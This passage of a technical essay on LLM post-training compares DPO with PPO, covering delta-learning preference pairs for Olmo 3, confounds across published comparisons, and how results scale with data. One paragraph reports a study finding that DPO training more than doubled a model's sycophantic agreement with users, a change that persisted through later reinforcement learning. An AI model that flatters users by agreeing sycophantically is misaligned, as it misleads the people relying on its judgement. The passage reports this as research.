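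The pairs in these recipes are very different from the human comparisons that DPO's derivation assumes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3 Think and 260,000 for the conversational version, Olmo 3 Instruct. Many come from delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes the preferred response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected one. Nobody compares the two, and the label records only which model wrote each response.

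Such labels do not follow a Bradley-Terry model of anyone's preferences. They always mark the larger model's response as preferred, even when it is worse, and neither response comes from the policy in training. The guarantee that DPO finds π∗ for people's true reward therefore does not apply. Here DPO pushes a model towards one kind of text and away from another, and the developers judge it by benchmark results.

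DPO can also change the model in ways that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that DPO more than doubled how often Olmo 3 7B agreed with users sycophantically, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training on delta-learning pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

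### What differed besides the loss

The next table lists the other differences in the main comparisons. "RL" stands for PPO or the other reinforcement learning method.

| Comparison | Preference data | Fresh responses and prompts | Source of RL's reward | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, sentiment | Same pairs | Fresh responses for PPO | Learned reward; true reward in a second test | Several penalty strengths for both; extra work on PPO |
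| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | Same pairs | Fresh responses and extra unlabelled prompts for PPO | Learned reward | Almost none for DPO |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Same pairs | Fresh responses for PPO | Learned reward | Much more for PPO |
| Xu and colleagues, SafeRLHF main results | Filtered pairs and extra fine-tuning for DPO only | Fresh responses for PPO | Learned reward | Much more for PPO |
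| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | Programs from the dataset for DPO; no pairs for PPO | Fresh programs for PPO | Test results | Much more for PPO |
| Ivison and colleagues, algorithms | Same pairs | Fresh responses for PPO; same prompts | Learned reward | β tuned for PPO |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Pairs for DPO; a reward model trained on such pairs for RL | Fresh responses for RL | Learned reward, also used for scoring | 13 to 18 runs per method |
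| *Apertus 1.5*, online DPO | Judge's scores for DPO; no pairs for RL | Fresh responses for both; different prompts | Automatic checks | DPO recipe from a later stage, with fewer responses per prompt |

These results show how well each method uses a limited set of preferences only where both methods get the same labels and the reward model is trained on nothing else. Four sets of results meet this condition. DPO was slightly ahead on Rafailov and colleagues' summaries. PPO was ahead on Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, Ivison and colleagues' five datasets, and the SafeRLHF runs that used all the pairs. Its lead ranged from under a point on Ivison and colleagues' benchmarks to a very large one on SafeRLHF.

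Even in these tests, PPO, unlike DPO, learned from its own new responses. A lead for PPO could therefore come from a more accurate reward, from the new responses, or from both. The CodeContests result is a different case because a program's test results are much better feedback than a preference. The Apertus experiment is about new responses and new judgements of them.

Testing whether DPO needs more comparisons than PPO would require training with both methods on different amounts of the same data. Xu and colleagues came close by repeating their dialogue experiment on part of Anthropic's dataset. PPO scored 0.602 on the smaller set and 0.718 on the full one, while DPO scored 0.544 and 0.615. The starting model scored 0.532.

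We can't tell from these four numbers whether DPO merely needed more comparisons. If it did, we would expect PPO's lead to shrink with more data, but it grew from 0.058 to 0.103. Yet DPO's improvement over the starting model rose from 17% of PPO's on the smaller set to 45% on the full one, so it seemed to be catching up. The smaller set also contained only comparisons for helpfulness, so the kind of data changed along with the amount. In Swamy and colleagues' cleaner test on summaries, the advantage of learning a reward first stayed about the same at every dataset size.
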